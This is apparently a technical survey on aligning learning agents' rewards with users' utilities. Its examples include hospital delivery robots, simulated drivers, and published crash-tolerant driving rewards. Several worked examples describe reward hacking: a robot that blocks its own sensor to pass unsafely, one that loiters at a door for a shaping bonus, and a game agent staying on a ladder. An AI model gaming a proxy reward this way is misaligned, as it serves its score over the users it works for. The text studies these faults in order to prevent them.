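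More data does not always help most where the derivative is largest. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, illustrate this with a vehicle that carries a package across five types of terrain and may slip on each. The trip takes 25.51 steps on average with probabilities estimated from samples, and 21.62 with the true ones. The result is most sensitive to slipping on the fourth terrain, where the derivative is 22.96, but that terrain already has 60 samples, while the first has only 12. Badings and colleagues calculate that one more sample would tighten the upper bound on the travel time by 2.74 steps if it came from the first terrain and by 0.07 if it came from the fourth. The first terrain's estimated chance of slipping was 0.50, and the true chance was 0.25. The third terrain has a derivative of zero because the vehicle's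 route never crosses it, so the designers can leave that estimate rough. The method works on models with over a million states.

Designers can often estimate the gradient from a single record of the system's behavior. Cao explains how to estimate the potentials by observing the system under its present design, without running any of the alternatives. Cao and Chen had developed this approach in *Perturbation Realization, Potentials, and Sensitivity Analysis of Markov Processes* (1997). The designers still have to know how a redesign would change the transitions.

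Accurate figures can also mislead if the users' states are too coarse. Suppose that half the ward's disturbances are patients startled by the robot, which last 1.25 periods on average, and half are medical emergencies, which last 3.75. The overall average is 2.5 periods, as $b = 0.4$ implies, and the ward is still calm 80% of the time. In a model that separates the two kinds, the derivative of the proportion of calm time is −0.8 with respect to the chance of a startle and −2.4 with respect to the chance of an emergency. The two-state model gives −1.6 for both, so it doubles the apparent benefit of a gentler robot even though it matches the ward's overall record. Designers need to separate any states that users would score alike but that the agent affects differently.

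### How far a gradient reaches

The derivatives describe small changes around the present design. For larger changes they can be badly wrong:

| Change from $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.4$ | Calm time estimated from the gradient | Actual calm time |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ falls to 0.05 | 88% | 88.9% |
| $b$ rises to 0.8 | 96% | 88.9% |
| $b$ rises to 1 | 104% | 90.9% |

Even if every disturbance ended within one period, the ward would be calm less than 91% of the time, because disturbances would keep starting. The gradient also changes as the design improves. Once $a$ has fallen to 0.05, lowering $a$ by a point is worth eight times as much as raising $b$ by a point, so a designer who kept using the original factor of four would undervalue prevention.

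Recomputing the gradient at each step deals with this problem, but the procedure stops wherever no small change helps. Cao notes that this may be only a local optimum, better than similar designs but worse than some quite different one. For example, small adjustments to a robot's speed might find the best speed for the corridor, but they would never lead to sending the medicine up in a lift, even if that would be better.

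Designers usually can't try every policy either. Cao calculates that a system with 100 states and two actions in each has about $10^{30}$ policies, and that a computer checking ten billion a second would need about three trillion years to get through them. But designers can compare a few very different designs by solving the chain for each, then use the gradient to refine the best one.

If users have set a threshold, the designers may not need a gradient. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) describes a method for finding exactly which parameter values meet or break a given limit. For the ward, one line of algebra shows that it is calm at least 90% of the time if and only if $b \ge 9a$. Starting from the present figures, the designers could meet this threshold either by improving prevention, which means lowering $a$ by less than 0.06 to 0.044,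 or by improving recovery, which means raising $b$ by 0.5 to 0.9. The required change in $b$ is about nine times the required change in $a$.

### Changes the agent cannot make

A gradient over the users' states may also point to a change that the agent's sensors make impossible. For example, the designers might find that the robot should behave differently when patients are asleep, although its sensors give the same readings whether patients are asleep or awake.

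Cao gives an example of how much this can lower an agent's payoff, although Cao uses it to argue for controlling systems by events. A robot leaves the central room of a maze, going up or down with equal probability. Traffic lights then send it left if red and right if green. After going up, the robot gains 100 on the left and loses 100 on the right. After going down, the payoffs are reversed. Both lights must show the same colour, so the controller has only one setting, the probability of red. The average payoff is zero whatever that probability is, because the expected payoffs from going up and going down cancel out. If the controller could detect which way the robot had gone and set the lights accordingly, the robot would gain 100 every time.

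The gradient for the single setting is zero everywhere, so a designer who looked only at that figure would conclude that there was nothing to improve. The gradients computed separately for the two directions are large and opposite, which shows that the controller would benefit from telling the directions apart. If designers can choose the action in each state independently, they can always find a better policy, when one exists, by studying the present one. They lose this guarantee when the agent cannot tell two states apart, because they can no longer choose the actions in those states independently.

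Designers can respond by taking the gradient only over changes the agent can make. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (Heck, Spel and colleagues, 2021) does this for controllers that see only part of the state and choose their actions partly at random. The method adjusts the probabilities of the actions, and it handles considerably larger models than earlier methods could. It finds good ways to use an agent's sensors, but it can't add distinctions that those sensors don't make.

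The other response is to give the agent something new to perceive. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a simulated driving agent that can sense its target speed, the cars around it and whether it is safe to change lanes. It cannot sense whether a passenger feels sick, but it controls its own changes of speed and lane, and one version loses reward for each change, as would suit a queasy passenger. Shapiro and Gervasio call such stand-ins surrogates. A reward built on them serves the user only under certain conditions.

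The user-level model lets designers estimate how much a surrogate feature would help before they install it. Suppose a slow run lowers $a$ to 0.08 when patients are asleep, because it is quieter, but raises it to 0.12 when they are awake, because the robot blocks their way for longer. A fast run has the reverse effect. If patients sleep half the time, a robot that always travels at the same speed, slow or fast, leaves the ward calm about 80% of the time. With a clock, the robot could go slowly at night and fast by day. If patients kept regular hours, $a$ would be 0.08 throughout, and the ward would be calm 83% of the time. If the clock were wrong about a quarter of the time, because patients nap in the day and lie awake at night, $a$ would average 0.09 and roughly half the gain would disappear.

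## When does maximising the agent's reward also serve the user?

A clock would help the hospital robot because the hour is a fair guide to whether patients are asleep. The designers still have to assign a reward to each action the robot might take at each hour, and they need to know whether maximising those rewards will make the robot do what its users want.

Economists study a similar difficulty between people, called the principal-agent problem. One person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ, and looks for a way to pay the agent that makes it worthwhile to do what the principal wants. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treats a user and a machine as principal and agent. The machine's only interests are those its designers build in, so they can set its reward as they please. But the reward can depend only on what the machine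 perceives and does, while the user thinks about the task in other terms.

LaCroix builds on the same economic model and traces misalignment to objectives, information, and the question of who the principals are. Shapiro and Schachter's theory deals with objectives and information for a single user. They also use "structural" more narrowly, for a relation between probabilities, whereas LaCroix uses it for questions of governance.

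### Structural and functional alignment

Let $y$ be the features that determine user utility, such as whether the robot passed a patient, and let $x$ be the features that determine the agent's reward. The designers choose $x$ from what the agent observes and does.

Structural alignment means that the agent can affect user utility only through features that its reward also depends on. Shapiro and Gervasio describe it as a conditional independence relation. In symbols, for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow,

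$$P(y\mid x,\pi)=P(y\mid x)$$

In words, someone who knew $x$ would learn nothing more about $y$ by finding out which policy the agent was using.

Functional alignment means that the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer if they had the same information as the agent. This condition is needed because a nurse who can see round a corner will sometimes prefer a different action from the one chosen by a robot that cannot, however well the robot is designed.

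Given structural alignment, the designers can achieve functional alignment through their choice of reward. For each perceived situation, they set the reward to the user's expected utility there:

$$R(x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,U(y)$$

The agent's expected reward under any policy is then

$$\sum_x P_\pi(x)\,R(x)=\sum_x\sum_y P_\pi(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,U(y)=\sum_y P_\pi(y)\,U(y)$$

which is the user's expected utility under the same policy. The last step depends on structural alignment. If $P(y\mid x)$ changed with the policy, the designers would have computed the reward from one set of probabilities while the user lived with another.

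This equality holds for every policy, not just the best one, so any change of policy that raises the agent's expected reward raises the user's expected utility by the same amount. The argument extends to a long series of decisions if the user's utility for the series is the sum of the utilities of its steps, discounted in the same way as the reward. A ward that minded a second fright in one day much more than the first would not meet this condition unless the designers added a feature that recorded earlier encounters.

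The reward combines the probabilities $P(y\mid x)$, which depend on the ward and the sensors, with the utilities $U(y)$, which come from the user. If another ward has the same corridors but different priorities, the designers can keep the probabilities, put in the new utilities and recompute the reward.

### A corridor sensor

Suppose, with new figures for the hospital robot, that a sensor at the mouth of the short corridor reads either "clear" or "busy". When it reads clear, the chance that a patient is in the corridor is 0.1. When it reads busy, the chance is 0.6. Passing a patient costs the ward 10 and a detour costs it 4. The rewards for going through the corridor are therefore

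$$R(\text{clear, pass})=0.1\times(-10)=-1 \qquad\qquad R(\text{busy, pass})=0.6\times(-10)=-6$$

and the reward for a detour is −4 whatever the reading. The robot passes when the sensor reads clear and takes the detour when it reads busy, and the ward could ask nothing better of a robot with this sensor.

The robot will still sometimes detour unnecessarily, because the corridor is empty on 40% of busy readings. Suppose a patient is in the corridor on half of all runs. The sensor must then read clear on 20% of runs and busy on 80%, since 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5. The robot averages 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−4) = −3.4 per run, both in reward and in user utility. It would average −2 with a perfect sensor and −4 with no sensor, when its best choice would be to detour every time. All three robots are functionally aligned with the ward, although the average loss with no sensor is twice that with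 a perfect one.

### The same sensor behind a cupboard

If the robot stands beside a linen cupboard that blocks its view, the sensor always reads clear. The reading then carries no information, so the chance of a patient is the overall rate of 0.5. Passing is worth −5 to the ward, but the reward for passing is still −1 because it depends only on the reading and the action. The robot therefore passes when it should take the detour.

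The consequences are worse if the robot can choose where to stand:

| Position and behaviour | Reward from reading and action | Reward with position added | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open view, pass if clear, detour if busy | −3.4 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Open view, always detour | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Blocked view, detour | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Blocked view, pass | −1 | −5 | −5 |

Under the original reward, the robot's best policy is to go to the cupboard and pass blind, which is the worst of the four for the ward. The designers' figure of 0.1 is correct in the open, where they measured it. But the robot's policy can change what a clear reading means. Structural alignment fails because the probability of a patient given "clear, pass" is 0.1 under one policy and 0.5 under another.

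When the designers add position to the perceived features, they assess three situations instead of two, and passing on a clear reading is worth −1 in the open and −5 beside the cupboard. The reward for every behaviour in the table then matches its value to the ward again, and the robot stays in the open.

Averaging over the two positions would not have worked. Suppose the designers had observed the robot for an equal number of runs in each position without recording which position it was in. The robot would have got a clear reading on 60% of runs, and a patient would have been present on 43% of those. The expected reward for passing after a clear reading would have been −4.3, so the robot would have taken the detour on every run, even when it had an open view of a corridor that was almost certainly empty. The 43% figure would also have been correct only while the robot kept splitting its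 time equally between the positions.

A reward can omit some features without harming the user. Patients probably differ in how much they mind the robot. If the robot cannot tell them apart, and nothing it does affects which of them it meets, the reward needs only an average penalty of 10. But if the robot can choose its delivery times, it can affect whether it meets the anxious patients on their way back from physiotherapy, so its reward features need to include the time of day.

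### Why alignment is always possible in principle

Position, like the clock, is a surrogate feature. To establish alignment with such features using Shapiro and Gervasio's method, designers first give the agent surrogates for some of the features that determine user utility. They then run assessment experiments in which they match each situation the agent perceives to one described in the user's terms, and set the agent's reward for the perceived situation to the user's expected utility for the matching one.

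Shapiro and Gervasio report that this can always succeed, for any user and any agent, which Shapiro had shown in a doctoral thesis in 2001. If no small set of features will do, the reward can depend on the agent's complete record of observations and actions. The following calculation shows why the complete record is enough. Write $h$ for the record. The probability that a policy produces both the record $h$ and the outcome $y$ splits into two factors. One, $W(h,y)$, collects the chances that come from the world. The other, $\Pi(h)$, collects the chances that the policy picks each of the recorded actions. The agent chooses on the basis of its record alone, so $\Pi(h)$ doesn't depend on $y$, and it cancels:

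$$P_\pi(y\mid h)=\frac{W(h,y)\,\Pi(h)}{\sum_{y'}W(h,y')\,\Pi(h)}=\frac{W(h,y)}{\sum_{y'}W(h,y')}$$

Structural alignment holds because the policy makes no further difference once the record is known. Suppose the robot sounds a horn before it looks. A patient may have stepped into a doorway that the sensor doesn't cover, so a clear reading after the horn is worth less than usual. Because the record includes the use of the horn, the designers can set a separate reward for that case.

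The calculation fails if something outside the record influences the robot's actions. For example, if a nurse sometimes steers the robot by remote control because she can see a patient, its movements carry information about patients that its readings lack. The designers would have to log her interventions as one more observation.

A complete record makes the assessment very large. The robot beside the corridor has three possible combinations of position and reading, and two actions, so a single run has six cases. If the designers had to treat every sequence of ten runs separately, they would face 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million, cases. Six are enough in this example because position and reading together are a good surrogate. Once the designers know those two, nothing that happened on earlier runs would change the chance of a patient. Shapiro and Gervasio say that the assessment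 can become "quite large" without good surrogates, and that they were still exploring ways to reduce the effort. So the theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists, but finding a short list of features that will support it remains difficult in practice.

### The "be all you can be" guarantee

An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and its designers know this before they send it out to learn. Shapiro and Gervasio call this the "be all you can be" guarantee.

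The timing matters because the designers of a learning agent do not yet have a policy to inspect, so they cannot say whether the robot will end up waiting in the open or going round by the lift. If the reward is aligned, they know that whatever raises it will also serve the ward. In Schoppers and Shapiro's approach, the designers hold the users' objective and use its gradient to guide their next redesign. Alignment instead gives the agent a translation of that objective, so the agent can make some of the improvements itself. The designers can then check the agent largely by checking its reward.

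The guarantee covers only the best the agent can do, which depends on its program as well as its reward function. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) compared two simulated drivers that had the same reward function but different programs. The flat program allowed every feasible action in every situation, more than 20,000 combinations in all. The structured program had the programmers' knowledge of driving written into it and allowed 24. The structured driver learned about a hundred times faster and was still earning more reward after 250,000 rounds of learning. The researchers had expected it to end up with less, since the flat program ruled nothing out. If the shared reward had exactly matched some passenger's expected utility, both drivers would have been aligned with that passenger, but the flat one would still have driven much worse. A learner also makes mistakes on the way to a good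 policy, and the guarantee doesn't limit the harm they do to the people around it.

Alignment also does not make the designers' assessments correct. If the true chance that a patient is present after a clear reading were 0.45, each pass would have an average utility of −4.5 for the ward, compared with −4 for a detour, but the robot would still assign passing a reward of −1 and keep doing it. The algebra above would still hold, because it assumes that the designers put the right probabilities and utilities into $R(x)$. Someone has to measure the probabilities on the ward and obtain the utilities from its staff and patients. Designers who can meet these conditions only roughly have to decide whether an imperfectly aligned agent is good enough to use. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, addresses that decision.

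Shapiro and Schachter also offer distinctions by which a principal can rank the expected quality of an agent's behaviour. Some such ranking is necessary because a hospital that knew only that its robot was aligned would not know how well it would perform, or even whether it had any sensors. The robots that averaged −2, −3.4 and −4 were all aligned.

### One driving skill, four drivers

The structured driver was written in Icarus, a programming language for agents that learn. Shapiro and Langley (2002), in *Separating Skills from Preference*, used it to test how much changing only the reward would change an agent's behaviour. Their simulator ran several hundred cars on a three-lane motorway loop with no entrances or exits. One car learned, and the rest followed fixed rules.

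On every cycle, the learning car's program works down a short list of priorities. If a collision is about to happen, the car brakes hard. Its next priorities are, in order, reacting to a slower car ahead in the same lane, adjusting its speed towards a target, and dealing with a faster car coming up behind. If nothing on the list applies, it cruises. At some points the program lets the agent choose between actions. With a slower car ahead, for example, the agent may cruise, slow down, move left or move right, but it may not speed up. The agent learns to estimate each option's discounted future reward as a weighted sum of its current observations, and takes the option with the highest estimate.

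Shapiro and Langley gave this one program four different reward functions:

| Driver | What its reward depends on | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Loses reward as its speed departs from the target | Followed other cars closely |
| Safe | Loses reward when the time to impact, ahead or behind, is short | Kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
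| Goldfish | Loses reward for each change of speed or lane | Kept the shortest following distance and cut off the fewest cars |
| Reckless | Gains reward for near misses and loses it for departing from the target speed | Sought out near collisions |

Some of the results would have been hard to predict from the rewards. The safe driver's reward did not include target speed, yet that driver departed from its target speed more than any other, apparently because it kept adjusting its speed to stay clear of other cars. The goldfish driver, named for an imaginary fishbowl in the luggage, followed closely because a car that resists changing speed tends to creep up on the one in front. Shapiro and Gervasio call this a cruise control effect.

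This experiment is good evidence that designers can produce very different behaviour from one program by changing only the reward, but not that the drivers would have satisfied anyone. It had no passengers, and the rewards used only features that the car could perceive, so it did not test user criteria that depend on anything else.

The goldfish driver's reward could leave out the event most likely to empty the bowl, an emergency stop, if its penalty for slowing down covers only the ordinary two-mile-an-hour reduction. The program triggers emergency stops automatically, but the driver's earlier choices affect how often they happen, and this driver learned to sit close behind the car in front. For someone with a real goldfish, the car could then affect user utility in a way its reward doesn't account for, as the robot did at the cupboard. Adding a penalty for emergency stops would fix this.

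### Separating permitted actions from preferences

The experiment also tested what Shapiro and Langley call the separation hypothesis, that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives". Game-playing programs have long worked like this. In a chess program, the rules determine which moves are legal, and a scoring function ranks them. In reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* had described programs that restrict which actions a learner may take in each state. A very simple one might allow only moves right or down.

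In Icarus, the reward has no influence where the program leaves only one action open. The reckless driver is rewarded for near misses, but it can't ram the car in front because emergency braking comes first in the program's list and the agent can't skip it. Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can write reward functions for Icarus agents without constraint. This is too strong for a designer who wants to satisfy a particular user, because the reward still determines what the agent does wherever the program allows more than one action. Designers can also use the program to enforce the thresholds in users' criteria. If a ward will not accept an action whatever its benefits, they can remove it from the program instead of looking for a penalty large enough to prevent it.

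Removing an action can also restore structural alignment. If the robot could never stop beside the linen cupboard, a clear reading would always mean a 0.1 chance of a patient, and a reward based on the reading alone would be correct. The designers can therefore either add a feature to the reward or remove the action, and removing the action requires one fewer assessment.

Both remedies need care, because a rule about permitted actions depends on the same sensors as the reward. "Never enter on a busy reading" would not stop the robot entering blind from beside the cupboard, where the sensor never reads busy. Enforcing a rule against stopping there would require a physical barrier or a robot that can detect its own location. Rules can also be too strict. The motorway program never lets the car accelerate when a slower one is ahead, even if there is room to pull out and a lorry is closing in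 from behind. An aligned agent would do the best the program allowed, which might still not be what the user wanted.

The rules may also change. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a version of Icarus that repairs the conditions of its skills when they fail and abandons skills with poor expected returns. Designers who approved the original conditions would also need to check the repair mechanism, because it could widen the circumstances in which the agent may act.

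### Communicating preferences before and after deployment

By 2004, this line of work had become a proposed methodology for building agents. People are reluctant to deploy autonomous systems because they seem risky, and the methodology attributes this to a failure of communication, whereas engineers usually blame the agents' lack of skill. On this view, an agent with a better representation of the user's interests would avoid unintended effects, and its builders could prove that it acted in the user's best interests. The cupboard robot supports this view, since it drives well and fails only because nobody told it that position matters. The flat driver counts against it, because no improvement in its reward would have made it learn in reasonable time.

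Under the methodology, the user or someone on their behalf must answer all the assessment questions at design time. Shapiro and Gervasio planned to let users keep communicating with the agent while it is in use. They modelled this on INCA, a scheduling assistant for emergencies involving hazardous materials. INCA shows its user several candidate schedules and adjusts the weights in a utility function each time the user picks one, so it learns preferences from decisions the user had to make anyway. For Icarus, they imagined a self-driving limousine with an opinionated passenger. If the passenger calls "Slow down!" while the car is cruising, the car slows down, provided that this is a permitted action, and adjusts its weights so that slowing down scores higher than cruising in similar conditions.

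They predicted that corrections would become steadily rarer and level off at a rate set by the best policy the car could express within its permitted skills. Adding parameters to the car's value estimates should lower that final rate but make the car slower to reach it. These were predictions for a planned experiment, not results.

Corrections of this kind would save the passenger from a long interview, but they come too late to support a guarantee before deployment. They also don't remove the need for structural alignment. A passenger may call "Slow down!" because she has seen an ambulance that the car can't detect. The car would attribute her correction to features it can detect, such as an empty lane and a steady speed, and would become more likely to slow down on open roads even when there is no ambulance.

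## How can a reward function look right and still be wrong?

The guarantee of alignment covers rewards that designers calculate from a user's utilities and measured probabilities, but many designers write the numbers by hand, giving points for progress and subtracting some for collisions. Each number can look sensible while the total favours behaviour that nobody wants. Designers can find some of these faults by doing arithmetic on the reward function before they train an agent. They have to find others by comparing the agent's model of the task with the user's model, or with the environment where the agent will work.

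### Ranking outcomes and gambles

Suppose the reward for a self-driving car is 10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −20 for crashing. Almost everyone would put these outcomes in the same order. But a car that sets out may or may not arrive, so its real choice is between staying parked and a gamble. If a proportion $q$ of trips end in a crash, driving scores on average

$$10(1-q)-20q = 10-30q$$

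which is above 0 whenever $q$ is below one third. A car that crashed on three trips in ten would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

With $G$ for the total reward of a trip, the break-even crash rate is

$$q^{*}=\frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Stakeholders who would tolerate only one crash in 100,000 trips can put that rate into the formula and solve for the penalty, which is 999,990. Many people could say how often a car would have to crash before they stopped using it, though few would have guessed a penalty near one million.

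In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks probability distributions over outcomes in the same order as the human stakeholder does. A reward function can fail this standard even if it ranks the individual outcomes correctly. Knox also notes that a correct penalty can be lost during training, because some learning programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If arriving earns a reward of 1 and a collision earns −1,000,000, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the collision's reward to −1 and raises the break-even rate to one crash in two trips.

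In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published research. They reviewed 19 publications on driving agents that learn from rewards and examined 10 in detail, writing to the researchers for missing information. For the nine reward functions where it was possible, they estimated the total reward for a successful trip, for a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and for staying parked. Under seven of the nine, the trip that crashed scored higher than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing video game. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes.

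The table gives three of the nine: the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, one for crossing intersections, and one for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none, since a crash beats parking |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 in 6 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1 in 26 |

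CARLA's reward function gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for wrecking the car. Of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's was the strictest, yet it still favoured driving at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. The paper prints −515.71 as the reward for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that figure produces the paper's break-even point.

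The intersection reward shows how a setting as innocent-looking as the time limit can change the result. The reward subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1. The version of the task with blocked views allows 60 seconds, so a car that waits out the limit loses 3. If nothing else changes, the crash rate at which crossing scores the same as waiting rises from one in six to more than one in three, even though the car sees less.

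These counts rest on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre trip where a paper gave no length. They cover papers from 2017 to 2020, so they do not measure current practice, but researchers still regard the problem as open. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites the same two faults, undesired risk tolerance and orderings that differ from human judgement, as difficulties in writing driving rewards by hand.

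One argument against very large crash penalties is that an inexperienced agent that crashes often would correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the task should determine how much risk is acceptable, regardless of how well the agent currently drives. Designers can begin training with a competent driver, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

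Gambles also expose faults unrelated to crashes. If a reward function scores each trip by the proportion of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. But Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi.

This check needs no trained agent, and users only have to rank a few outcomes and name an acceptable risk. It can't reveal problems with outcomes that nobody included. To find those, Knox and colleagues suggest looking through the reward function for missing attributes, such as passengers' comfort, and for attributes it counts twice. For example, a reward function with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalizes the same dent twice.

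### A score for partial agreement

The ordering check shows that a reward is wrong but not how wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories (records of what an agent did) or gambles over them, and a program compares the same pairs by expected reward. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ disagree and there are no ties, the score is

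$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In a study with 11 people who build learning agents, access to the score raised the rate at which they chose rewards that trained good agents by 41%.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it can hide a dangerous disagreement. For example, users might compare a successful trip, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing and a 90% chance of a successful trip. Most people would rather stay parked than take the gamble. But if the rewards for success, parking and crashing are 10, 0 and −50, the gamble has an expected reward of 4 and beats parking. The coefficient is still 0.67 because only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, even though that pair determines whether a car that crashes on one trip in ten should drive at all. Raising the crash penalty to 100 brings the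 coefficient to 1, but driving would still beat parking at any crash rate below one in eleven. The designers learn only about the risks they ask about, so they should include a gamble close to the highest crash risk that users will accept.

It also matters who makes the comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that has a language model write many reward functions for a racing game and trains agents only on those with the highest alignment scores. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the trained agents in pairs. A reward function could score well against that model's judgements even if players disagreed with them.

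### Means treated as ends

A learning agent may take a long time to stumble on the outcome its designers want, so they often reward steps towards it as well, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, where designers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward.

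Even a small reward for a useful step can do substantial harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. At each step there, it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching the means state, where it earns $-1$. From the means state, it can stay or move on to the end state, where it earns a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

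A hospital robot waits in the pharmacy, where an order arrives with probability 0.01 each minute. It then spends a minute at the ward door, which has a value of −1 to the ward because the robot is in the way, and a minute handing over the medicine, which has a value of 100. An average cycle lasts 102 minutes and is worth 99, or 0.97 a minute. Suppose the designers encourage the robot to reach the ward by setting the reward at the door to 5 instead of −1. The robot can then collect 5 a minute by standing at the door forever, without delivering any medicine.

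| Ward and behaviour | User utility per minute | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet ward, deliver | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Quiet ward, stay at the door | −1 | 5 |
| Busy ward, deliver | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| Busy ward, stay at the door | −1 | 5 |

On the quiet ward, the robot that maximises its reward never delivers anything, and its average utility of −1 is the lowest possible. Any door reward above 0.99, about a hundredth of the reward for a delivery, has the same effect. On the busy ward, where an order arrives with probability 0.1 each minute, the same 5-point door reward does no harm. Marklund and colleagues derive the general condition, which implies that a door reward of $M/20$ prevents deliveries only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19.

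Testing on the busy ward would therefore miss the fault. This is a weakness of designing rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the trained agent behaves well. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In a later survey that Knox reports, 92% of the 24 experts had too.

The theorem is more general than a bonus at a door. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*(s)$ the value of state $s$, meaning its performance potential under the best policy. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, for some positive $c$ and some constant $k$,

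$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

On the quiet ward, with the pharmacy's value set to 0, the value is 97.1 at the door and 99.0 at the handover. The door's value is high even though its own reward is negative. If the designers mix this value into the reward, the robot stays at the door once $\beta$ exceeds about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, the best policy under the proxy is the worst for the user when $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For a minimum degree of one tenth, their proof covers every case with $M$ above 900 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/30.

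The theorem applies only to this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever some states earn high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have high value and are easy to visit often but earn well below the average reward. This conjecture is plausible, and designers can check an explicit model for both conditions.

A reward learned from people's choices can have the same problem, because people look ahead when they choose. A nurse would rather see the robot carry medicine to the door than stay in the pharmacy, since a delivery should follow. A common learning method treats such a choice as evidence that the door itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant if people choose by value and compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all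 the states. The door would then earn 97 points a minute more than the pharmacy. Similarly, an agent trained on learned rewards for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy, modeling each choice as depending on both the rewards so far and the value of the final state, and learning the two separately. For hand-written rewards, Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) follows similar advice by deriving the reward's terms from outcomes that users name, then using preference questions to narrow the terms' weights.

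Designers who still want to give hints can use potential-based shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded score for states. Over an endless run, the discounted terms cancel until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. With no discounting, the robot would gain a bonus on reaching the door, lose it on leaving, and earn nothing extra by staying. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such shaping preserves the order of all gambles over trajectories that have the same distribution of starting states.

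Designers can detect this fault before deployment by comparing the average reward for lingering in each state that allows it with the best average for completing the task. They also need to learn from users which states are good in themselves, and it helps to ask about whole histories rather than single states. A nurse who compares the door with the pharmacy may pick the door, but she would not choose an afternoon with the robot standing at the door over an afternoon of deliveries. If the designers already have a faulty reward, they may be able to keep most of it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for correcting a hand-written reward using people's preferences.

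### A reward for the world as the user pictures it

Besides choosing the wrong numbers, a user can choose a reward that would work if their beliefs about the agent's environment were true, but fails because they are mistaken. Suppose a ward manager gives the robot a reward for reaching the ward and a small penalty for each minute. She does not mention the isolation room because she believes its back door is always locked. The door is actually open and the room is a short cut, so the robot goes through it.

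Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat a reward as the user's attempt to bring about some expected behaviour. They write each expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits a set of states $S_e$:

$$\sum_{s\in S_e} x^{\pi}(s)\;\;\mathcal{O}\;\;k$$

Here $x^{\pi}(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ stands for a relation such as $=$ or $>$, and $k$ is a number. The manager expects the frequency to be 0 for the isolation room and greater than 0 for the ward.

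A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model. It is misspecified if it is human-sufficient but some optimal policy in the agent's model breaks an expectation. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the agent's model. The manager's reward is misspecified, but because it is human-sufficient, she could check her reasoning repeatedly without finding a mistake.

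Sometimes no reward works in both models. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed up which is which. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the agent press the unsafe switch. This rules out any method that searches for a single true reward to use in both models.

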